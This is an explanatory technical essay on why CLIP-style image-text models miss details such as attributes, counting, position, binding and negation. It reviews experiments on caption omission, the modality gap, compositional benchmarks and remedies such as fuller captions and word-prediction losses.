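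A positive bias means that sharing an object makes two images more similar than sharing an attribute does. Most of the 98 pretrained models that the team examined had a positive bias, although models trained on larger datasets had a smaller one. The bias did not predict how well a model recognised attributes. Models that were better at recognising objects were generally better at recognising attributes too.

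*Two Effects, One Trigger* argues that CLIP is biased toward objects because captions are more likely to mention the objects in a picture than their attributes. A picture of a dog usually has "dog" in its caption, whereas most pictures of brown things have captions without "brown". This is true even though attribute words are more common than object words in LAION-2B captions overall.

To test this, the team made images of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, stroke thickness, swelling and fractures. Every caption named the digit, which served as the object. The images stayed the same while the captions named from one to all five of the other attributes. As captions named more attributes, object bias fell and accuracy rose. In another experiment, the team chose a factor other than the digit, such as colour or thickness, to appear in every caption, and the bias shifted to that factor.

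They also varied the chance of a mention separately from overall word frequency. In the first row of this table, every word is equally common across the dataset, but every caption names the digit and only some name the attributes. The last three columns give the image encoder's object bias for three embedding sizes.

| Captions naming size | Captions naming colour | 12 entries | 15 entries | 18 entries |
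|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 47% | 80% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 73% | 90% | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

In the last row, "large" is five times as common as any single digit, yet the digit still influences the embeddings more, so overall word frequency cannot be the cause. Omission is not the whole cause either, because the captions in that row omit nothing and a third to two thirds of the original bias remains. One likely reason for the remaining bias is that recognising the digit lowers the loss more, since it rules out about nine in ten mismatched captions, while recognising the size rules out only half.

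### The modality gap

*Two Effects, One Trigger* attributes a second effect, the modality gap, to the detail that captions leave out. The modality gap is the separation between image embeddings and text embeddings, which occupy different regions of the shared space in CLIP and most similar models. The simplest measure of the gap is the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. The paper also uses a relative measure, from 0 to 1, that compares the distance between true image–text pairs with the typical distances among images and among texts.

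One explanation for the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings is that a photograph could have many possible captions. The image encoder cannot determine which one it has, so it cannot place the photograph exactly on its caption's embedding. Once true pairs are as close as the missing information allows, training can lower the loss only by moving mismatched pairs further apart. The loss pushes images away from mismatched texts but not from other images, so this moves the two modalities apart.

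In the digit experiments, the gap shrank as captions named more attributes. The team then trained three CLIP models on CC12M, one with full captions, one with half of each caption and one with a quarter, and again the gap was smaller with fuller captions. This experiment did not measure object bias, so the evidence that omission causes that bias comes from the digit experiments. The models trained on full and half captions ended with almost the same loss on held-out pairs, but the full-caption model was clearly better at finding the right caption for an image.

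A further test removed language. Two identical encoders started from the same weights and learned to match each photograph to itself. The relative gap after training was 0.006. When one encoder received a random crop half the time, so that it often had less information than the other, the gap was 0.149.

Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, instead attribute the gap to how training starts. Newly initialised encoders place images in one tight cluster and texts in another. They show that early training flattens each cluster along the line between the two. All images then have one value in that direction and all texts have another, so the direction no longer helps to distinguish true pairs from mismatched ones. Once the matching probabilities are balanced across both modalities, the loss has no gradient along the line, and the gap stays. In their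 simulations, the gap remains even when every point has a perfect partner and no information is missing.

A modality gap can therefore arise even when captions omit nothing. But the initial clusters do not explain why the gap on CC12M depended on how much of each caption the team kept. Both causes probably contribute. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists several other proposed causes, including the temperature, mismatched pairs and insufficient training.

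A wide gap also doesn't reliably indicate a bad model. Across the 98 models, those with wider gaps did slightly better, because larger models tend to have both higher accuracy and wider gaps. Among models trained on the same dataset, a smaller relative gap correlated with better performance in seven of ten comparisons, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant.

Closing the gap between image and text embeddings after training does not restore missing detail. In one test with CLIP, shifting the text embeddings raised the similarity between matching image and text directions from 0.39 to 0.86, but accuracy on attributes stayed at 19.7%. Chowers and colleagues also found that closing the gap left ordinary accuracy unchanged, though it made their models less sensitive to small disturbances such as a reworded prompt. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that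 no single consequence of the gap, or remedy for it, applies to every task.

### The tasks on which CLIP was weak

Radford and colleagues reported that zero-shot CLIP did badly at classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in lymph-node tissue, counting objects, recognising German traffic signs and judging the distance to the nearest car. Missing detail in captions explains some of these failures much better than others.

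Distance is the clearest case. A photograph taken from a car shows roughly how far away the next car is, but hardly anyone would put that in a caption. Counting is a less extreme case, because captions sometimes give numbers. Kamath and colleagues estimated how often LAION-2B's captions contain numbers, positions, negations and references to time. They searched for keywords, then checked samples by hand to see whether the picture showed what the words described. They then tested five sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on LAION, along with language models that accept images.

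| Skill | Estimated share of LAION-2B captions | OpenCLIP's accuracy | Best language model tested | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of objects | 0.1% | 26–31% | 98.5% | 25% |
| Counting | 1.7% | 43–64% | 92.3% | 11.1% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 12–13% | 64.7% | 25% |
| Before or after | 0.2% | 52–59% | 97.0% | 50% |

OpenCLIP scored well above chance only on counting, the skill with the most examples. The counting images came from LAION, so OpenCLIP may have trained on them, though with different captions. It scored below chance on negation because it tended to ignore the word "not" and choose a caption that named something in the picture. The word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION's captions, a larger share than the usable examples of all four skills combined.

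More data of the same kind did not solve the problem. Kamath and colleagues compared 32 OpenCLIP models trained on between 80 million and 2 billion pairs. With scale, the models improved slowly at counting, only slightly at negation, and not at all at positions or references to time. Adding translated captions from other languages did not help overall and lowered the smallest model's counting score from 43.4% to 23.3%. One would expect this if writers everywhere omit the same things.

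The language models in the table date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Even these models nearly solved the position test, which used four simple relations between two household objects. Their scores show that the images contain the answers. But the models differ from CLIP in design as well as training data, so the scores don't show that better captions alone would have taught CLIP to find those answers.

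A small experiment suggests that the scarcity of counting examples is only part of the problem. Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an open language model that accepts images, on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, still far below the human score of 100%. Fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary examples, 6.9% of which involved counting, raised accuracy to 50.7%. The fine-tuning was brief, so the experiment does not show how much a full training run with more counting examples would achieve.

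The other weak tasks have different causes. People who post a scan of a tumour probably say that it is one, but such scans rarely appear on the web with captions. Satellite images also seem to be poorly covered, and class names that few people would use in a caption make the problem worse. The German traffic sign dataset came without class names, so prompt bias may explain part of the failure there. People also tend to mention a sign in a caption only when it is the subject of the picture, so omission probably contributes.

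### Captions written for microscopy

Fluorescence microscopy shows what captions written for a task can change. In these images, a glowing marker shows where a protein is in a cell. Biologists want to know which part of the cell is glowing and which cell line, or laboratory population, the cell comes from. In *MicroCLIP*, Ruan, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested general models on 59 combinations of cell part and cell line. OpenAI's CLIP scored 3.0%, SigLIP 2 3.1% and Perception Encoder 3.3%, compared with 1.7% for guessing.

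GPT-6 did better on an easier version with ten possible answers, identifying 12 of 30 images correctly. In one example, it accurately described the relevant pattern of light in the image but named the wrong cell part and cell line.

Ruan and colleagues collected 2.5 million training images and gave each one three captions. The first named the cell part and the cell line. The second, written by a language model, gave background knowledge about both. The third, written by another model that received the image and its category name, described the brightness, shapes and background in that image. The team then trained an existing CLIP model with the usual contrastive loss, choosing one of the three captions each time an image appeared.

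The resulting model, MicroCLIP, scored 98.5% on the 59 combinations. It scored 67.7% on 64 new combinations of cell parts and cell lines that had each appeared separately in its training data, compared with 5.1% for the best general model. The general models had not been trained on microscopy images, so these comparisons mix the effect of captions with the effect of training on such images. The team also trained versions of MicroCLIP on the same images with different captions, which separates the two effects.

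| Captions used in training | Familiar combinations | New combinations | Right description found for an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category names only | 97.4% | 56.5% | 15.8% |
| Names and image descriptions | 98.9% | 63.9% | 28.4% |
| Names, image descriptions and background knowledge | 98.9% | 66.4% | 37.1% |

Category names were enough for familiar combinations, because they contained everything that test asked about. They were much less useful for finding the right description among 1,000, which depends on differences between images of the same category. With names alone, those differences are image-only information, and adding descriptions of individual images nearly doubled the score. (A model wrote the test descriptions in the same way as the training ones, so some of the gain may come from familiar wording.)

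Background knowledge raised the score further, although it is the same for every image in a category and so adds no information about a particular image. The largest single gain came from adding about 610,000 ordinary pictures with their own tags and descriptions, which raised the score from 39.4% to 61.5% in a version that also balanced the categories. None of that text described a microscopy image, so the missing detail in the original captions cannot have been the only problem. The text encoder probably also needed more training on descriptive language.

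## Whether omitted detail is lost or only beyond the reach of text

CLIP's loss allows an image encoder either to discard a detail that captions omit, such as a car's colour, or to keep it in a direction that no text embedding uses. If the encoder kept the detail, a better way of reading its output would recover it, but recovering a discarded detail would require a different image encoder.

### Three ways to look for missing detail

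A linear probe is the most direct test. If a linear classifier can learn a detail such as colour from frozen image embeddings, the embeddings contain it in an easily readable form, unless the classifier is relying on something that merely correlates with colour in that dataset. Even if the embeddings do contain the colour, there may be no sentence that can pick it out. If the probe fails, the detail could still be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot read.

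Another test keeps the image embeddings and changes the text side. The simplest version multiplies every text embedding $y$ by a learned matrix $A$, so that its similarity to an image embedding $x$ becomes $x \cdot Ay$. Suppose photographs of red and blue cars have the embeddings (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, −0.6, 0), while the texts "a red car" and "a blue car" have (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) and (0.8, 0, 0, −0.6). Both encoders represent colour, but in different entries, so all four similarities are 0.64. A matrix that moves the fourth entry of each text embedding to the third raises the similarity to 1 for matching pairs and lowers it to 0.28 for mismatched ones. If the test succeeds, both encoders had kept the detail but represented it in ways that didn't match. Failure is harder to interpret, because the problem could be in the image embeddings, the text embeddings or the matrix.

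A language model attached to a frozen image encoder usually receives much more than the embedding. The last layer of a Vision Transformer has one output for each patch of the picture and one summary output, from which CLIP computes the embedding. At 336 pixels there are 576 patch outputs, and most such language models use these instead of the summary. A right answer therefore shows that the detail is somewhere in the encoder, but not that it is in the embedding. A wrong answer may come from an error by the language model. However, as *Multimodal Language Models See Better When They Look Shallower* (2025) points out, no language model can reliably answer questions about detail missing from the encoder's output.

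### What probes with labels recover

Radford and colleagues' linear probes scored 10 to 25 points above zero-shot CLIP on most datasets, and 9.2 points above it on ImageNet. Some of this gap must be detail that the prompts failed to pick out, but a probe trained on labels also learns patterns specific to one dataset. The ImageNet probe kept much of its advantage on ImageNetV2, whose makers closely followed ImageNet's procedure. But it scored lower than the prompts on artistic renditions (by 4.7 points), household objects in unusual positions (3.8) and sketches (2.8). The 9.2 points therefore overestimate the useful detail that text misses.

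The tasks on which zero-shot CLIP was weak differ in how well its image features separate the classes. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features with one labelled image per class beat the prompts, so the features separated the classes better than the class names did. On German traffic signs, a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features beat one trained on features from the best ImageNet-trained network by almost 15 points. But linear classifiers on CLIP's features did badly at counting objects and detecting tumours, so for those tasks the features themselves seem poor, or at least hard for a linear classifier to use.

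### Tests of word order

A photograph of a mug in some grass shows the same things as a photograph of some grass in a mug. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 items of this kind, each with two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order. The text score is the share of items for which a model picks the right caption for each photograph, and the image score is the share for which it picks the right photograph for each caption. Guessing gives 25% on each score. The group score is the share of items for which the model does both. This requires both true pairs to score higher than both false ones, which happens by chance one time in six.

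| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |

A model can score below chance because the choices within an item are linked. If two captions have nearly the same embedding, both are likely to match the same photograph best, and the model fails the item. A model that completely ignored word order would score zero.

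Some of these failures have causes other than word order. Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, found only 171 items that test word order without some further difficulty. In 38 items the deciding detail was small, blurred or otherwise hard to make out, and CLIP's image score on those was zero. Other items needed outside knowledge or had awkward captions. CLIP still did badly on the 171 items without these difficulties, so the criticism bears more on the size of the word-order failure than on whether it exists.

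Diwan and colleagues suspected that the models' main trouble was connecting images with text, because paraphrases of an item's two captions often formed clearly separate groups in the text embeddings. That evidence comes mostly from two models other than CLIP, for which a linear boundary separated the groups more than 80% of the time, compared with 3.5% for CLIP. A more flexible probe did about 10 points better than chance on CLIP's text embeddings, so they contained some of the distinction, but little of it in a form that a linear boundary could separate.

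Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, built ARO, a benchmark of more than 50,000 cases. One part pairs a photograph with two captions that differ only in which adjective goes with which noun. For example, the correct caption describes a crouched cat and an open door, and the wrong one describes an open cat and a crouched door. CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They also shuffled the words of captions in ordinary image searches and found that accuracy fell only slightly. A list of what a picture contains is usually enough to find it among thousands of others, and CLIP is trained on the same kind of search.

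However, many of ARO's wrong captions are nonsense, such as "the grass is eating the horse", so a model can reject them without the picture. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *SugarCrepe* that scoring captions only for plausibility or grammar beats the best CLIP models on nine of ten tasks from benchmarks of this type. A high score on ARO is therefore weak evidence that a model connects words with the right parts of a picture. CLIP's low score is still informative, because CLIP failed even though the nonsense captions made the test easier.

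Hsieh and colleagues used ChatGPT to write fluent, plausible wrong captions for their replacement benchmark, also called SugarCrepe. People removed any that happened to be true, and Hsieh and colleagues balanced the rest so that plausibility and grammar no longer revealed the correct caption. CLIP with a ViT-B/32 encoder scores 80% when the wrong caption replaces something, 73% when it adds something and 62% when it only swaps two things. It detects changes in the contents of a scene more readily than changes in their arrangement.

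### Binding within images and within text

Binding means connecting each attribute to the right object, as in "a red cube and a blue sphere". Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested it separately in images and in text. They used computer-generated scenes with two objects and trained one linear probe per object, for example to name the colour of the cube. The test scenes contained colour and object combinations that were absent from the probe's training data.

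| Scenes | Probe on images | Probe on text | Choosing between the right and the swapped caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (simple shapes) | 96% | 100% | 58% |
| PUG:SPAR (animals) | 99% | 99% | 53% |
| PUG:SPARE (animals, attributes independent of position) | 95% | 100% | 50% |

Random guessing would score 12% or 25%, depending on the dataset, but that is too low a baseline. A model that detects red and blue in a scene, but not which object has which colour, would still name the cube's colour correctly half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore trained encoders to recognise the colours without connecting them to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text. Probes on CLIP's image embeddings beat that baseline by 30 points, which is good evidence that the embeddings encode which colour belongs to which object. The margin for text is only half as large.

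They then kept both encoders frozen and trained a matrix for the text embeddings, using captions with swapped attributes as extra wrong answers. Accuracy at choosing the right caption rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE. A matrix applied to the text embeddings cannot add information about a picture, so the image embeddings must have already contained the binding. They argue that CLIP's training does not depend on binding, so it does not push the two encoders to represent it in matching directions.

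Gains were smaller on real photographs. With a matrix trained on COCO, accuracy rose from 63% to 69% on ARO's attribute test and from 62% to 74% on SugarCrepe's swapped captions. Accuracy on ARO's relation test rose more, from 63% to 82%, but this may be partly because the matrix learned to score scrambled captions lower regardless of the picture. That shortcut would not work in the computer-made scenes, where the swapped captions are as plausible as the right ones.

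Binding also weakens in crowded scenes. As Koishigarina and colleagues added objects to the CLEVR scenes, the accuracy of the image probes fell from about 90% to about 60%, while the text probes stayed above 80%. At least one kind of binding remains in the image embeddings of crowded scenes, but detecting it takes labeled examples. In a separate test, a classifier trained on the image embeddings could tell whether there was a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, with more than 80% accuracy for up to 35 objects. Prompts did no better than chance.

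### Position and the patch outputs

Left and right are harder to recover than colours. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, a language model that gets its image features from the same frozen CLIP encoder. They tested both on What'sUp, a set of photographs that differ only in where one household object is relative to another. A model had to choose the right caption for both photographs in a pair. The researchers also trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 that received only the encoder's summary output.

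| Model | Left or right | On or under | In front or behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L/14, 336 pixels) | 1.9% | 23.3% | 7.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with patch outputs | 68.9% | 52.4% | 72.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with the summary output only | 8.7% | 8.7% | 12.7% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The patch outputs clearly contain the positions, and the summary seems to contain much less about them. The table can't prove that the summary lacks them, since a language model might need different training to read a single output. But changing only the text side didn't help either. Li and colleagues froze the image encoder and fine-tuned CLIP on LLaVA-1.5's training data, with additional captions in which left and right were reversed, and CLIP then answered 1.0% of the left-or-right pairs correctly. The embedding may still contain a little about position, because they used small batches, and Koishigarina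 and colleagues report some improvement on a different spatial test after training their matrix on spatial examples.

Detail may also fade in the encoder's later layers. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) reports that CLIP's early layers mostly represented colours and simple patterns, its middle layers objects, and its late layers whole scenes. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes a model that takes features from three depths of the encoder for this reason.

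### Photographs that CLIP embeds almost alike

In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong, Liu and colleagues present the best-known evidence that detail is really lost. They searched ImageNet and a LAION collection for pairs of photographs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, which learns from images alone. The differences within a pair were often plain, such as a dog facing left in one photograph and right in the other. They wrote 300 questions about 150 pairs, and people answered 95.7% of them correctly. Most of the language models tested did worse than guessing when they had to get both questions about a pair right.

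Two embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still 18 degrees apart, and a probe can use a small difference if it is consistent. Li and colleagues tested this on a version of the benchmark that has captions instead of questions. CLIP matched both captions correctly for 20.7% of the pairs, while LLaVA-1.5 did so for 49.6% with the same image encoder. Much of the detail that CLIP seemed to have lost was therefore still in the patch outputs.

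The other half of the pairs remains unexplained. Tong and colleagues improved LLaVA's answers by adding DINOv2's features to CLIP's, which suggests that CLIP's features lacked some useful information. But Li and colleagues got about the same improvement, 6%, by changing only LLaVA-1.5's decoding method, so the language model had evidently not been using all the information in the encoder's output. *un²CLIP* (2025) reports that training CLIP's image encoder further also raises scores on the caption version.

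### Whether a single vector can hold it all

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that no training could fully solve these problems, because CLIP represents each image and text as a single unit-length vector and compares them by cosine similarity. They list what an ideal space would need and try to prove that a space that represents basic contents correctly cannot also represent binding, position or negation.

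For binding, let $u$ and $v$ be the embeddings of a typical cube and a typical sphere, and let $r$ and $b$ be the text embeddings of "red" and "blue". In their model, colouring an object moves its embedding a little towards the word for the colour, and a picture of two objects is the sum of the two embeddings, scaled back to length one. Before scaling, a red cube with a blue sphere is

$$(1-\delta)(u + v) + p\,r + q\,b$$

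where $\delta$, $p$ and $q$ are fixed numbers. A blue cube with a red sphere gives exactly the same sum, so no prompt, probe or matrix could tell the two pictures apart.

The argument assumes that a colour shifts every object in the same direction and by the same amount, apart from random noise. It also assumes that the embedding of two objects must be as close as possible to both and as far as possible from everything else, which forces it to be a plain sum. The paper's stated requirements are weaker. For instance, a picture of a cube and a sphere need only be more similar to "cube" than to the name of an absent object. A sum with a small extra component for each pairing would meet that requirement and still keep the two pictures apart, if the space has spare dimensions. The proof therefore rules out embeddings that add up their parts, but not every single-vector space.

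CLIP's own embeddings aren't plain sums, since plain sums would not have let the probes reach 95% in two-object scenes. The matrix trained by Koishigarina and colleagues did help while keeping one vector per image, although Kang and colleagues also say that re-projecting CLIP's embeddings cannot help.

The argument about negation has a similar gap. Kang and colleagues require "dog" to be the text least similar to "not a dog", and conclude that the second embedding must be the exact opposite of the first. "Not a dog" and "not a cat" would then be only as similar as "dog" and "cat". They want the negated pair to be more similar, since both texts fit most pictures. But the opposite vector is not the only choice. Let $t_x$ be the embedding of an ordinary text and $c$ a direction at right angles to all ordinary texts, and define

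$$t_{\text{not } x} = \frac{c - t_x}{\sqrt{2}}$$

One spare direction is enough to satisfy both requirements. "Dog" is still the text least similar to "not a dog", and the similarity of two negated texts is now $(1 + t_x \cdot t_y)/2$, which is larger than $t_x \cdot t_y$ whenever the two texts differ.

An experiment by Li and colleagues points to a different limit, which is that CLIP must compute an image's vector before any question is asked. They turned LLaVA-1.5 into a CLIP-like model that produces a single vector per image and compares it with captions by cosine similarity. When the model received a question along with the picture, it got 95.1% of the left-or-right pairs correct. Without the question, it got none. A single vector can thus represent position well enough when the encoder receives the question, but computing one vector that serves every possible question is much harder.

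Kang and colleagues propose keeping the patch outputs. Their method compares every patch with every word and trains a small network on the resulting table of similarities, while CLIP stays frozen.

| Test | CLIP (ViT-B/16) | SigLIP | Patch-and-word table from frozen CLIP | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding in simple scenes (CLEVR) | 20.2% | 13.3% | 39.9% | 25% |
| Attributes in photographs (ARO) | 61.8% | 48.4% | 68.1% | 50% |
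| Positions (What'sUp) | 30.5% | 26.0% | 63.7% | 25% |
| Negation (NegBench, COCO photographs) | 41.5% | 26.3% | 48.6% | 25% |

Position improves most, which agrees with the results from LLaVA-1.5. So even if the impossibility proof is too strong, the patch outputs contain detail that the usual comparison does not use.

### Negation

Negation differs from the other cases because it needs no additional visual detail. An encoder that can recognise a dog already captures enough detail to determine whether "no dog" is true of an image, so the problem should be on the text side.

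In *Omni-NegCLIP*, Xu (2026) tested incorrect captions that deny something in the picture and correct captions that deny something plausible but absent. Standard CLIP did badly on both. Fine-tuning the early layers of the text encoder raised scores by up to 53% on the first kind and 12.5% on the second.

In the first test, the wrong caption always contains a negation, so a model can learn to avoid words like "no" without using the picture. Hsieh and colleagues left negation out of SugarCrepe for this reason. In the second test, a model receives one negated caption and chooses between two pictures, so the shortcut doesn't work. The gain on the second test is smaller, but it better supports the view that the text encoder is at fault.

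### Which details survive, and in which encoders

In simple scenes, CLIP's image embeddings retain which attributes belong to which objects, but comparing the embeddings with text doesn't recover this information. In crowded scenes, some of it is probably lost. The patch outputs retain position, but little of it seems to reach the image embedding. A classifier trained on labels can largely recover the classes of satellite images and traffic signs. The number of objects is the detail most likely to be lost, because even probes trained on labels predicted it poorly.

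These conclusions apply mainly to OpenAI's models. Tong and colleagues tested larger and newer encoders on the caption version of their benchmark, which has 15 pairs for each of nine kinds of difference. The table shows the average over all nine and the scores for five.

| Model (images at 224 pixels) | Average | Colour and appearance | State and condition | Viewpoint | Quantity | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
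| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 19.3% | 53.3% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| MetaCLIP, ViT-H/14 | 25.2% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| EVA-02-CLIP, 5 billion parameters | 33.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 26.7% | 13.3% |
| SigLIP, So400m/14 | 37.8% | 66.7% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 40.0% | 26.7% |
| DFN, ViT-H/14 | 39.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% | 53.3% | 26.7% | 20.0% |

Tong and colleagues conclude that larger models and more data help with only two kinds of difference, colour and state. But each kind has only 15 pairs, so one pair changes a score by 6.7 points, and the scores for individual kinds are too noisy to show whether this is true. Judging by the averages, which are more reliable, training seems to matter more than size. DFN, with about a billion parameters, did better than a model five times as large. Higher resolution brought no clear benefit. OpenAI's model rose from 19.3% to 20.0%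 at 336 pixels, and DFN fell from 39.3% to 34.8% at 378.

The comparison favours the newer models to some extent, because the search picked photographs that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 in particular separated poorly. It also relies on captions, so a higher score could come from a better image encoder or a better text encoder. Progress on one kind of detail need not carry over to another. SigLIP scored nearly twice as high as OpenAI's model on these pairs, yet both models scored 1.9% on What'sUp's left-or-right pairs.

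## Whether fuller captions or other objectives restore the detail

If CLIP misses detail mainly because captions omit it, training on fuller captions should restore the detail. Experiments only partly support this. Fuller captions have improved image search, but in some cases they have made classification much worse. Omission also can't be the whole explanation, because a model can fail to learn a detail that its captions include. Training only requires the model to distinguish an image's caption from the others in the batch, which may not require that detail.

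### Detail that the matching task does not need

If a caption states a fact that is true of half the images in a batch, a model that detects that fact can rule out half of the competing captions. Fifteen unrelated facts of this kind are enough to single out one caption in CLIP's batch of 32,768, because $2^{15}$ is 32,768. Once the model matches a pair confidently, the gradient for that pair nearly vanishes, so the model would learn almost nothing from a sixteenth fact.

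What CLIP learns from a caption depends on the other captions in the batch. A caption about a bear inside a river mostly teaches it about bears and rivers, unless the same batch contains a caption about a bear outside one. In *SuperCLIP*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched 10 million web captions from DataComp for such cases. They found 219 that mentioned a bear and a river, and two of those also contained "inside" or "outside". With batches of about 16,000, those two captions would land in the same batch roughly once in 600 passes through the data.

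Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, tested whether an easy clue can keep a model from learning the rest of a caption. They gave each photograph in Flickr30K and COCO its own number, overlaid that number in handwritten digits at the top of the picture, and added it to the end of the photograph's five captions. This left the original words and nearly all of the picture unchanged. They fine-tuned CLIP on these pairs and trained VSE++, a smaller contrastive model, from scratch.

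Both models matched the test pairs perfectly when those pairs also had numbers. The table shows how often each model found a correct caption for a photograph when the test pairs had no numbers. The last two columns are for attempted remedies.

| Model and test set | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | With caption reconstruction | With perturbed similarities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30K | 86.9% | 57.2% | 64.0% | 73.8% |
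| CLIP, COCO | 63.8% | 13.6% | 18.9% | 23.4% |
| VSE++, Flickr30K | 52.6% | 0.1% | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| VSE++, COCO | 42.2% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

VSE++ had learned to match only the numbers. CLIP did worse than before fine-tuning, so it had lost some of what it learned in pretraining. The digits themselves did little harm. When Bleeker and colleagues put numbers on only the images or only the captions, where they could not help with matching, CLIP's scores held steady and VSE++'s fell slightly at most. When both had matching numbers, drawing them from a larger range did more damage, because each extra binary digit halves the remaining candidates and leaves fewer to tell apart by their real content.

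Bleeker and colleagues also offer a theorem that contrastive training never keeps everything an image's several captions mention. Like Liang and colleagues' theorem, it assumes that the embeddings keep only what the matching task requires. In the experiment, VSE++ lost even the content that all five captions shared, which the theorem does not predict.

Caption reconstruction adds a second task, in which a small network uses the caption's embedding to predict the vector that a separate language model gives the same caption. The text encoder therefore can't keep only the number. The other remedy perturbs the similarities at each training step to weaken whatever features the model currently relies on. It helped CLIP more than reconstruction did but didn't help VSE++, which had no earlier knowledge to draw on. Neither remedy brought scores back to normal.

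Ordinary captions do not contain a serial number that also appears in the picture, though a caption that gives the product name printed on the packaging comes close. The experiment is therefore better evidence that shortcuts can displace other content than of how often they do.

### Replacing web captions

Santurkar and colleagues found that replacing the titles of 100,000 Flickr photographs with model-written captions greatly improved CLIP's features. Results at web scale have been less encouraging. In 2024, Xianhang Li and colleagues used the language model LLaMA-3 to write longer captions for 1.3 billion web images. *SmartCLIP* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) cites Li and colleagues' finding that training on these captions instead of the originals lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 74.1% at finding Flickr30K photographs from captions.

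Zhao and colleagues compared the original captions with the longer ones, and standard CLIP with SuperCLIP, their version with an added word-prediction loss. All the models used ViT-B image encoders trained on 512 million examples.

| Model | Training captions | Zero-shot accuracy, 38 datasets | Right COCO photograph found | Right COCO caption found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Original | 43.4% | 29.0% | 46.7% |
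| CLIP | Long | 27.8% | 23.6% | 40.5% |
| CLIP | 80% original, 20% long | 42.8% | 32.7% | 50.2% |
| SuperCLIP | Original | 44.5% | 31.3% | 47.8% |
| SuperCLIP | Long | 31.4% | 30.6% | 47.2% |
| SuperCLIP | Original for matching, long for word prediction | 45.1% | 34.1% | 51.2% |

Training CLIP on long captions alone lowered its classification accuracy by 15.6 points. Zhao and colleagues blame the contrastive loss, which they argue cannot make full use of rich text. The retrieval results fit this explanation, since adding word prediction, as SuperCLIP does, raised the share of COCO photographs found from 23.6% to 30.6%, slightly above CLIP trained on the original captions. But the explanation does not account for most of the fall in classification accuracy, because SuperCLIP still lost 13.1 points.

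Prompt bias is a more likely cause. A class prompt such as "a photo of a dog" looks much more like a short web caption than a paragraph of description. The generated captions may also leave out names that the original text supplied, such as a breed or an aircraft model, when the captioning model cannot recognise them. Either cause would explain why keeping the original captions for 80% of the examples avoided nearly all of the loss. Testing the long-caption model with equally long prompts would help to distinguish the two causes.

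Mixing fuller captions with the short originals raised CLIP's retrieval of COCO photographs by 3.7 points over the originals alone, while classification barely changed. With the larger ViT-L encoder, classification improved as well, from 45.7% to 46.8%. Li and colleagues chose the 80/20 ratio after an extensive search, so a developer who guessed at the proportions might do worse.

### Making the image encoder predict each word

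SuperCLIP's extra loss stops a model from ignoring words once it has found the right caption. For each pair, it works as follows:

1. Split the caption into tokens and mark which of the 49,408 tokens in CLIP's vocabulary occur in it.
2. Give each token $c$ a weight $w_c = \log\big(D/(1+n_c)\big)$, where $D$ is the number of captions in the dataset and $n_c$ is the number that contain the token.
3. Scale the weights of the caption's own tokens to add up to one. This gives the target distribution $\hat{y}$.
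4. Average the image encoder's outputs and pass the result through one linear layer, which gives a probability $p_c$ for every token in the vocabulary.
5. Add the penalty $-\sum_c \hat{y}_c \log p_c$ to CLIP's contrastive loss.

Rarer words, which are more informative, get larger weights. If "a" appears in half of all captions, "cat" in one in a hundred and "orange" in one in a thousand, their weights are about 0.7, 4.6 and 6.9. In a caption with only these three words, "orange" would make up 57% of the target and "a" 6%. Removing the weighting lowered ImageNet accuracy from 47.1% to 44.8% in a shorter run.

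This penalty does not depend on the other captions in the batch. An image encoder that has already matched the orange cat to its caption is still penalized if it fails to predict "orange". The method brings back the word prediction that Radford and colleagues dropped, but uses it alongside matching.

With 512 million examples, the added loss raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 60.5% to 63.5% for ViT-B and from 66.1% to 70.1% for ViT-L. With 12.8 billion examples, ViT-L gained only one point, from 79.0% to 80.0%. Much of the benefit is therefore faster learning. The linear layer adds only 0.077% to the model's computation.

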